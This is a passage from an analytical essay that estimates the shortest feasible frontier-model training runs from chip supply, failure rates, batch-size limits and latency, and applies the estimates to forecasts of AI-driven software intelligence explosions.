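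The same site would need 5.8 million of today's Blackwell chips (the GB200 and GB300 generation) and have a failure every 31 seconds. Only 7 percent of the time would be productive, so the run would take 25 days, longer than on Colossus 2. The developer could finish in 9 days by using about 1.5 million chips and leaving most of the site idle. Using more chips than that would not shorten the run unless the software recovered from failures more quickly.

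### Unlimited chips

If chips were free and never failed, latency would determine the shortest possible run. For the original 41 trillion tokens, the latency formula gives a minimum of 1.1 hours with batches of 44 million tokens and 12 hours with batches of 4 million. The extra 20 percent of data raises the first figure to 1.3 hours.

These times are far out of reach. To do 5e26 FLOP in 1.1 hours at normal utilization, a developer would need about 310 million chips, roughly 20 times the world's stock in January 2026. At Colossus 2's cost per H100-equivalent, that would come to about $10 trillion. Even the 12-hour run would need 28 million chips. As runs get shorter, chip supply becomes a limit first, followed by falling utilization and failures, and latency becomes one only much later.

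Failures alone would prevent the 1.1-hour run, because in a cluster of 310 million chips, one would fail about every 0.6 seconds. If each failure pauses training for 80 seconds, the run is shortest with 1.5 to 1.7 million chips, even if the developer can buy more. With Rubin chips, a cluster of that size is the tenfold site, so the shortest run takes 4 days until pauses get shorter or one failure no longer stops every copy of the model.

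Estimates of feasible training runs depend heavily on ideal conditions. In *Introducing the distributed training interactive simulator*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2024) simulated how large an efficient three-month run could have been in 2012, using the gaming GPU that trained AlexNet, an early image classifier. The result was 1e26 FLOP, enough for a model as big as GPT-4, on 16 million GPUs costing about $5 billion. But the simulator assumes that nothing breaks. If each GPU failed once every 50,000 hours, one in that cluster would have failed every 11 seconds.

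The three cases compare as follows:

| | Colossus 2 | Ten times larger | Unlimited chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 1.1 million | 1.1 million | 1.1 million |
| Time per step | 0.91 seconds | 0.15 seconds | 4.3 milliseconds |
| Productive share | 77 percent | 48 percent | 100 percent, assumed |
| Length of run | 15 days | 4 days | 1.3 hours |
| Extra training compute | 20 percent | 20 percent | 20 percent |
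| Chip time, relative to a run without waste | 1.6 times | 4 times | no upper limit |
| Binding constraint | number of chips | bandwidth and failures | latency |

The chip-time row includes time when chips sit idle as well as time spent on extra data. Running on ten times as many chips shortens the run by a factor of less than four, so the run uses about two and a half times as much chip time.

### Which inputs matter most

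The next table changes one input at a time. Each run uses 20 percent extra data, except where the batch is fixed at 4 million tokens. The last column assumes no failures and unlimited chips.

| Change | Colossus 2 | Ten times larger | Latency alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 days | 4.0 days | 1.3 hours |
| Batch fixed at 4 million tokens | 21 days | 7.5 days | 12 hours |
| Batch limit of 17 million tokens (Merrill) | 16 days | 5.4 days | 3.5 hours |
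| Batch limit of 120 million tokens (faster growth in Zhang's data) | 15 days | 2.8 days | 29 minutes |
| Muon or SOAP, limit of 133 million tokens | 15 days | 2.7 days | 27 minutes |
| 185 layers instead of 120 | 15 days | 4.6 days | 2.1 hours |
| All latencies ten times lower | 15 days | 4.0 days | 8 minutes |
| One failure per 30,000 chip-hours | 18 days | 6.5 days | 1.3 hours |
| One failure per 134,000 chip-hours | 13 days | 2.5 days | 1.3 hours |
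| 20 seconds lost per failure | 13 days | 2.3 days | 1.3 hours |
| 3 minutes lost per failure | 21 days | 10 days | 1.3 hours |
| Half the utilization | 31 days | 7.9 days | 1.3 hours |

On Colossus 2, the length of the run depends mostly on utilization and hardly at all on the batch law, the optimizer or the depth of the model. Larger batches mean fewer steps, but each step takes proportionally longer because the chips are already fully occupied. Muon or SOAP can still help somewhat if the developer keeps the batch at 44 million tokens. If the critical batch size is three times higher, that batch wastes about 7 percent of the data instead of 20, which saves more than a day and a half.

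On the larger site, the time lost per failure matters most. Cutting it from three minutes to 20 seconds shortens the run from 10 days to 2.3, while raising the batch limit from 17 million to 133 million tokens, the full plausible range, only halves it. Batch size matters most in the last column, where the run time is the number of steps multiplied by a fixed delay. So how far the critical batch size grows, the question that has received the most theoretical attention, has little effect on what a developer could do with today's chips.

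### Runs that engineers shortened on purpose

Engineers have been competing to shorten training runs since 2017, mostly with much smaller models. That year, Goyal and colleagues at Facebook trained ResNet-50, an image classifier, on the 1.28 million photographs of ImageNet in one hour. They used 256 GPUs, batches of 8,192 images and 90 passes through the data, for a total of about 14,000 steps of 0.26 seconds each. A few months later, Akiba and colleagues at Preferred Networks, a Japanese company, finished in 15 minutes using 1,024 GPUs of the same type and batches of 32,768. Their run took about 3,500 steps, also of 0.26 seconds each. The fourfold speedup came entirely from taking fewer steps, as the identity for wall-clock time predicts when the number of chips and the batch size grow in proportion.

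By 2019 Yamazaki and colleagues at Fujitsu had cut the training time to 74.7 seconds, using 2,048 newer GPUs and batches of 81,920 images. Their run needed about a tenth as many steps as Goyal's, and each step took about a fifth as long. The model was slightly less accurate, at 75.1 percent instead of 76.3.

In the same year, You and colleagues at Google trained the language model BERT in 76 minutes. The standard run had taken 81 hours on 16 of Google's TPU chips, with a million steps of 512 text sequences each. They used 1,024 chips, batches of up to 65,536 sequences and a new optimizer, LAMB, which scales each layer's update to the size of that layer's weights. The run took 8,599 steps and needed no extra data. It used 64 times as many chips as the standard run and was 64 times faster. A second run, with batches of at most 32,768 sequences, took 100 minutes and was 49 times faster than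 the standard run.

Both contests began with batches far below the critical size. Frontier developers already use tens of millions of tokens per batch, so they have much less to gain from larger batches.

The 2026 round of MLPerf is closer to current practice, and its speed-ups fall well short of proportional. Nebius, a cloud company, trained Llama 3.1 8B to the benchmark's target in 72 minutes on 8 B300 GPUs. The fastest result in NVIDIA's table took 4.46 minutes on 1,024 GB200s. The DeepSeek-V3 results come from the same round:

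| Test | Chips | Time | Increase in chips | Speed-up | Share of proportional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, up to 65,536 sequences | 16 → 1,024 | 81 hours → 76 minutes | 64-fold | 64-fold | 100 percent |
| BERT, up to 32,768 sequences | 16 → 1,024 | 81 hours → 100 minutes | 64-fold | 49-fold | 76 percent |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 → 1,024 | 72 → 4.46 minutes | 128-fold | 16-fold | 13 percent |
| DeepSeek-V3, GB300 | 4,096 → 8,192 | 3.09 → 2.02 minutes | 2-fold | 1.5-fold | 76 percent |
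| DeepSeek-V3, GB200 | 4,096 → 8,192 | 4.38 → 3.34 minutes | 2-fold | 1.3-fold | 66 percent |

The Llama comparison involves two types of chip, though they are equally fast by Epoch AI's conversion. Each doubling of the chips made the Llama 3.1 8B run 1.5 times as fast on average. The cube-root rule gives 1.6, but the estimate for the tenfold site uses that rule only beyond 3.6 million GPUs. If each doubling from Colossus 2 to the tenfold site gave only the average speedup seen for Llama 3.1 8B, the run at the larger site would take 6.6 days instead of 4.

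The shortfall may come from both lower utilization and larger batches, which need more samples. Step times help separate these effects for Llama 3.1 405B, the largest dense model in the round. Microsoft's Azure reached the target in 7.07 minutes on 8,192 GPUs, according to NVIDIA's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest*. At the step time in Feedbagel's summary, that is enough time for at most 334 steps. Steps took just as long on 7,168 GPUs, so the extra 1,024 GPUs shortened the run only to the extent that a 14 percent larger batch reduced the number of steps.

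Comparing results from different rounds is less useful, because the chips change. In the previous round, according to NVIDIA, the GB300 system trained the 405B model more than four times as fast as the H100's generation. Under Epoch AI's conversion, it would be only 2.5 times as fast. Some of the difference probably comes from 4-bit arithmetic, which H100-equivalents leave out. A developer who could train the running example with 4-bit numbers might therefore finish sooner than estimated.

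The benchmarks provide almost no information about failures. Azure's run used about 965 GPU-hours, so at one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours it had a 2 percent chance of being interrupted. The running example would have several thousand interruptions on Colossus 2.

### Mistakes that spoil the estimate

The easiest mistake is to mix definitions of the critical batch size. A planner who combined the 221 million tokens from the 2018 definition with the 20 percent of extra data from Zhang's would expect the run to take 15 days on Colossus 2, but it would take 25.

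Another mistake is to divide the training compute by the speed of the fleet and assume that utilization stays the same. With the tenfold site at 40 percent utilization, this gives 2.5 days instead of 4. For Llama 3.1 8B on 1,024 GPUs, the same calculation gives 34 seconds, an eighth of the actual time.

The estimate also covers only the final run. Before that run, the developer has to measure the critical batch size and retune the optimizer. If the measurements use a tenth as much data as the run, the share that Merrill's team used on OLMo 7B, they alone would add a day and a half on Colossus 2. Post-training comes after the run. If the developer finds a serious bug halfway through the run and has to start again, that adds another week.

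## What the shortest run implies for the pace of AI self-improvement

Training frontier models in 15 days instead of three months would matter most if AI systems did the research themselves, because each new model could then help design the next. In a software intelligence explosion, AI systems do all AI research and improve AI software faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought concludes in *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that retraining would slow such an explosion but not stop it. He calls the paper a rough note, and it relies on a condition about parallel training that he mentions only in passing.

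### Five doublings become six

Davidson measures acceleration by how many times software must double before the pace of software progress doubles. His rough estimate is five, though it could be as low as two or above ten. At five, each doubling takes about 13 percent less time than the one before. If the first takes a month, infinitely many doublings take 7.7 months in total, so software in the model becomes infinitely good by then. Davidson expects real progress to run into other limits first.

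Retraining adds a step to each cycle, because the AI systems have to find better software and then train a new model with it. The cycle runs twice as fast only if both steps take half as long. Five software doublings halve the research step. A sixth halves the training step if the developer uses it to train an equally good model with half the compute, instead of a better model with the same compute. The pace of progress then doubles after every six software doublings instead of five.

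The formula behind these totals is

**time for the whole explosion = time for the first doubling ÷ (1 − 2^(−1/*n*))**

where *n* is the number of software doublings per doubling of pace. Going from five to six raises the total from 7.7 to 9.2 months, or 19 percent, which matches Davidson's figure of about 20 percent. Retraining matters more if progress would otherwise accelerate very quickly. If software had to double only once, retraining would raise *n* from one to two and make the explosion 71 percent longer.

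Davidson assumes that research stops while a model trains. In practice the two overlap, so this overstates the delay. He also assumes that developers can parallelize training enough that cutting a run's compute shortens it by the same proportion. If they can't, he writes, retraining could slow an intelligence explosion much more.

### Why his spreadsheet shows a longer delay

Davidson also simulated an explosion in a spreadsheet. It starts just after a developer has trained a model that can do all AI research, using 1e29 FLOP over 100 days. Software is then doubling about every month, roughly ten times as fast as in early 2025. In the version with retraining, half the compute goes to research and half to training. These are the times until software becomes infinitely good:

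| Software doublings per doubling of pace | No retraining | Retraining, first run 100 days | Retraining, first run 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 27 months | 16 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 16 months | 10 months |
| 2 | 3 months | 10 months | not given |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 4.6 months | 3.2 months |

In the spreadsheet, retraining makes the explosion take about three times as long if the first run lasts 100 days and about twice as long if it lasts 30. Davidson attributes the gap between these results and his theoretical estimate of 20 percent to different starting points. The theoretical argument assumes that automation is gradual and developers shorten their runs as research speeds up, so by the time software improves ten times as fast, a three-month run would already take about nine days. The spreadsheet assumes a sudden jump, in which research becomes ten times faster while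 runs still take 100 days.

Dividing the compute may explain another part of the gap. Davidson says that with half the compute, doubling the total research done would take about 60 days instead of 30. But he also says that both versions begin with the same 35-day doubling time for software. If research does run at half speed, that alone would double the length of the explosion, and the 30-day runs would add almost nothing.

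The spreadsheet doesn't include retraining from scratch, either. A single model keeps training, and each day of training improves it more as the algorithms get better. Ege Erdil, who helped develop the data-movement model used for step times above, built a version in which every new model starts from zero. Davidson mentions this version but doesn't report its results. If an existing model took 100 days to train and new algorithms are four times as efficient, a new model needs 25 days on the same chips to catch up. With algorithms 20 times as efficient, it needs five. Catching up after starting over therefore takes less time as software improves, as long as developers can make runs that short.

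### What an efficiency gain buys

The 1e29 FLOP run in the spreadsheet tests that condition. By the rules of thumb for the running example, it would train a model with 29 trillion parameters on about 580 trillion tokens. Zhang's batch-size law limits each batch to 154 million tokens, so with 20 percent extra data the run takes 4.5 million steps. To finish in 100 days, each step must take 1.9 seconds. That needs around 30 million H100-equivalents, about 20 times as many as Colossus 2 has.

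If better algorithms halve the compute needed for an equally good model, and the model stays compute-optimal, its parameter and token counts both fall by a factor of √2. The number of steps falls by 17 percent and the time per step by 40 percent, which together halve the length of the run. Further savings shorten the run in proportion until the steps become too short to keep the chips busy. For H100 servers, the shortest efficient step is about 0.15 seconds with 120 layers and 0.47 seconds with the roughly 380 layers that the Chinchilla trend suggests for a model this large. Runs reach that limit after compute has fallen 10- to 32-fold, when they take three to ten days. Davidson's condition therefore holds for the first three to five halvings, if failures on such a large cluster don't take up too much time.

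Beyond that point, the fleet has more chips than the run can use efficiently, and further savings shorten the run only by reducing the number of steps or layers. For a run on *D* tokens, the largest efficient batch grows as *D*^0.47, so

**minimum number of steps ∝ *D* ÷ *D*^0.47 = *D*^0.53**

A fourfold saving in tokens therefore only halves the number of steps, because a run with less data must also use smaller batches. A smaller model trained on the same tokens needs just as many steps as before. The next table shows what this does to Davidson's figure of five doublings:

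| What better algorithms save | Length of run after halving the compute | Halvings of compute needed to halve the run | Software doublings per doubling of pace | Length of explosion, relative to no retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anything, while all chips stay busy | 50 percent | 1 | 6 | 1.2 times |
| Tokens only, at the batch limit | 69 percent | 1.9 | 6.9 | 1.4 times |
| Tokens and parameters, with fewer layers | 76 percent | 2.5 | 7.5 | 1.5 times |
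| Tokens and parameters, same number of layers | 83 percent | 3.8 | 8.8 | 1.7 times |
| Parameters only, same number of layers | 100 percent | impossible | no further doubling | infinite |

The batch-size limit therefore slows acceleration but doesn't end it, unless all the savings come from smaller models. In Davidson's most aggressive case, software would need to double only once. With the values in the fourth row, it would need to double 4.8 times, and the explosion would take 3.7 times as long.

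These figures could be too pessimistic. Zhang's team varied the amount of data but kept the training method the same, so their experiments don't show what happens to the batch limit when a better method needs less data. If the limit depends on the loss rather than the amount of data, as in Kaplan's law, a method that reaches the same loss with half the tokens could keep the same batch size and halve the steps. Researchers could also aim directly for fewer steps. An optimizer that allows batches three times as large cuts the minimum number of steps to a third, even if it saves no compute.

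A problem that could make the figures too optimistic comes up in Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They cite evidence from Gundlach and colleagues that better pretraining algorithms have helped large runs more than small ones, with yearly gains of 2.5-fold at frontier scale and 1.5-fold at small scale. A developer who shrinks a run would then lose part of the gain that was supposed to make the shorter run possible. As an extreme case, Cunningham's team write capability as

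capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* the training compute. While *A* is much smaller than *T*, doubling *A* lets the developer halve *T*. Once *A* exceeds *T*, better algorithms no longer help, and halving the compute cuts capability to a quarter. The team do not claim that AI works this way, and they note that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large runs simply because runs were growing.

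### A lower bound on the length of a run

Some parts of a cycle may not get shorter at all. In Davidson's model, a lower bound would apply to the training step, but the research step could still shrink towards zero. He puts the gap between frontier models at one to two years, of which training takes about three months. Suppose a cycle has 360 days of research followed by 90 days of training. If training still took 90 days, even instant research would make the cycle only five times faster. The maximum speedup would be 30 times with 15-day runs, as estimated for Colossus 2, and about 110 times with four-day runs. Better algorithms can shorten these runs further, but tests before release, post-training and restarts after bugs also take time.

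Davidson's claim that training runs "get progressively shorter over time" depends on run length having no lower bound. If the first run takes 100 days and each later run takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many runs fit into 200 days. If no run can be shorter than four days, 47 runs fit into the first year, and if the minimum is 15 days, only 15 do. Each model could still be much better than the last, but only a finite number of models could be trained in any given period.

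Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, works out the effect of a fixed delay mathematically. His delay covers the whole time between an improvement in AI and the faster research it makes possible, so the training run is only part of it. The central quantity is a reproduction number, like the one for an epidemic:

*R* = χ*a* ÷ σ

Here *a* is how strongly better AI raises research productivity, χ is the share of this gain that survives the development process, and σ is how quickly further progress becomes harder. A small extra improvement leads to larger ones in later cycles if *R* is above one, but its effects die away if *R* is below one.

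The delay does not appear in this condition. Long training runs therefore can't prevent self-amplifying progress, which supports Davidson's main conclusion. But they do limit its speed. However fast the research itself becomes, an extra improvement grows at a rate of at most

ln *R* ÷ delay

The effect of a small extra improvement can grow at most *R*-fold per cycle. If *R* is 1.5 and everything except training takes 15 days per cycle, the effect can grow about fourfold in a year with a 90-day training run and about 140-fold with a 15-day run. These figures don't measure the growth of AI capability as a whole, and *R* falls as progress becomes harder.

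A fixed delay also rules out the infinite progress in Davidson's model. During any period as long as the delay, all the research relies on AI systems whose quality was settled before the period began, so progress in that period is finite. An explosion could still be very fast, but it would speed up from one generation to the next instead of within a generation.

### Forecasts without a separate training time

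Some well-known forecasts are fast enough for the length of a run to matter. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, which accompanies the AI 2027 scenario, predict a median of about one year from a superhuman coder to an AI that is vastly better than the best humans at every cognitive task. They assume no increase in training compute. For each stage, they estimate how long humans alone would take and then divide by how much AI speeds up the research:

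| Stage | Humans alone | Speed-up from AI, start to end of stage | Median calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years | 5 to 25 times | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 times | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to general superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 times | 0.16 years |

The method has no separate term for the length of a training run. The last stage takes 58 days, which is shorter than one frontier run today but long enough for three 15-day runs. Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that developers can apply better algorithms almost immediately to train better AIs. In response to general objections about bottlenecks, they say that if part of the work can't go faster, AI researchers can still get more from each experiment by choosing much better ones. This is a good answer for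 the amount of progress per run, but better experiments don't add runs. Their last stage therefore needs very large gains from a few models, much shorter runs, or improvements that don't require new pretraining. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the forecast in December 2025 and puts the full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous model did.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate about a 60 percent chance that an explosion compresses more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 percent chance that it compresses more than ten. Their simulations start when AI can replace every researcher at a company with 30 copies working 30 times as fast, which speeds up software progress 2- to 32-fold. To account for retraining, they also ran a variant with one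 additional software doubling for each doubling of pace. The results barely changed, and the chance of ten years' progress in one rose slightly, from 17 to 19 percent. The increase may be noise, or it may reflect their assumption that retraining also makes progress slow down more gradually once improvements become hard to find.

Davidson and Houlden's choice of parameters helps explain why retraining made so little difference. They state that software doubles about five times before the pace doubles, but the median values in their simulation imply about 20. Halving the length of a training run raises that to 21, which hardly matters. They also measure software in equivalent numbers of AI workers. They estimate that this number doubles every three months, while training efficiency doubles every six. In those units, halving the length of a run takes two doublings instead of one, and seven or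 eight at the batch-size limit if the number of layers stays the same. Their variant has no lower bound on run length.

A minimum run length would matter most in the fastest scenarios. Davidson and Houlden give a 41 percent chance of three years' progress within four months, which they equate with a 1,000-fold increase in effective compute (training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms). Eight consecutive 15-day runs fit into four months, so each new model would need to multiply effective compute by about 2.4. Only one 90-day run fits, so a single new model would have to provide the entire increase, unless the rest came from improving existing models.

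Cunningham and his co-authors ask whether AI progress could accelerate without any growth in human labour or compute. In their simplest calibration, this requires each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent. They estimate that each point has recently raised productivity by about 9 percent. The estimate spreads a fourfold productivity gain reported by Anthropic's engineers over the 16 index points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. They think the fourfold gain is probably an overestimate, but that the return per point is rising.

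The calibration does not include a training delay. Like Burtsev's condition, it concerns whether progress accelerates by itself. If the return is below the threshold, shorter runs would bring each improvement into use sooner but would not cause self-sustaining acceleration.

### Do experiments run short of compute first?

Many critics of the intelligence explosion think compute for experiments would limit it first. AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, and a million researchers would have to share the same clusters. Epoch AI's Erdil and Matthew Barnett, whose argument Kokotajlo and Lifland discuss, expect a software-only explosion to improve efficiency less than tenfold before it slows down. Six AI safety researchers, polled informally, estimated that a tenfold cut in compute would reduce research speed to about 60 percent of its original level. Kokotajlo and Lifland lower this to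 40 percent for frontier research, which depends more on compute. They estimate that a company whose researchers all worked 30 times as fast, with the same chips, would make progress only about seven times as fast.

The evidence for either side is poor. Ho and Whitfill (2025) argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that previous estimates of the returns to AI research rest on flawed data and models. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how far extra researchers can make up for a lack of experimental compute, but the result was inconclusive, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

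Cunningham's team cite an Epoch AI estimate that only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs, and similar estimates for Chinese companies and for the open OLMo 3 models. A company that allocates compute sensibly uses most of it for whatever contributes most to progress, so OpenAI seems to have valued experiments far more than larger or more frequent final runs. AI systems that do research also need chips to run on. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

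Experiments face the same speed limits as final runs. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that training runs and experiments contain computations that must wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more experiments at once, but only technological advances, such as faster chips, shorten each experiment. By the *D*^0.53 rule, an experiment with a hundredth of the tokens still needs about 9 percent as many steps as the full run. If the full run can't take less than four days, a test with the same number of layers and the same time per step takes at least eight hours, however quickly an AI researcher thinks of it.

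Trammell adds that researchers need ways to divide, coordinate and recombine their work. If these methods improve more slowly than the number of AI researchers grows, progress accelerates more slowly, and in some cases automation raises its growth rate only once. This would slow the research step in Davidson's cycle as well as the training step.

Compute for experiments currently looks like a tighter limit than the length of a final training run. Run length becomes important only once research is so fast that good ideas have to wait for a new model.

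### One fast run or several slower ones

A developer with a site ten times the size of Colossus 2 could train the running example in about four days using the whole site, or divide the site into ten parts and train ten different models side by side in about 15 days. Training one model at a time wastes more compute, so it produces fewer than four models in 15 days instead of ten, but the developer can apply what it learns from each model to the next.

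The better choice depends on how predictable the gains are. Suppose the gain from each new training method is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The best of ten parallel models then gains μ + 1.54σ on average, while three fast runs in a row gain a total of 3μ on average. The fast runs do better if μ is more than about 0.77σ, assuming gains add up and the developer has a new method ready every four days. The ten parallel runs are the better choice if most ideas fail, or if nobody can tell from small experiments which ones will work.

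Trammell's concern about AI researchers applies to this choice too. Copies of the same model tend to have the same biases, so ten training methods they propose may be very similar. The spread σ would then be small, which would favour the fast runs.

Starting the ten slower runs a day and a half apart would give the developer a new model every day and a half, but each model would still use methods at least 15 days old. Frequent releases therefore don't speed up the feedback from one generation to the next, because the speed of that feedback depends on the delay in Burtsev's model.

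Fast runs also leave fewer chips for experiments. If final runs would use 10 percent of a company's compute without any waste, they would use 40 percent with the fourfold waste estimated for the ten-times-larger site. The share left for other research would fall from 90 to 60 percent, which would slow research by about 15 percent if its speed depends on compute as Kokotajlo and Lifland assume. That is a modest slowdown in exchange for getting each new model weeks earlier. Training many more models would slow research much more, since at a 10 percent share, ten times as many runs would use all the chips even without waste. A developer that used the whole site for one four-day run after another would also have no chips left for the research that would make each model better.

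### How often developers start from scratch

Developers can still improve a model between pretraining runs by post-training it, continuing its pretraining on new data, giving it better tools or making it cheaper to run. Davidson leaves these gains out of his analysis and notes that they could allow a very fast intelligence explosion without any retraining.

Developers have disclosed little about how often they start a new frontier model from scratch. DeepSeek is a partial exception. Its R1, V3.1 and V3.2 models, all released in 2025, build on the pretraining run that produced V3 in late 2024, so one run supported about a year of releases. OpenAI's gains over the same period also seem to have come mostly from post-training, if the interpretation of its loss figures mentioned at the start is right. xAI has announced monthly models trained from scratch, which would be the other extreme.

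If Davidson's gap of one to two years between frontier models still held, cutting the training run from 90 days to 15 would shorten the cycle by only 10 to 20 percent. The same cut would more than halve a four-month cycle, from 120 days to 45.
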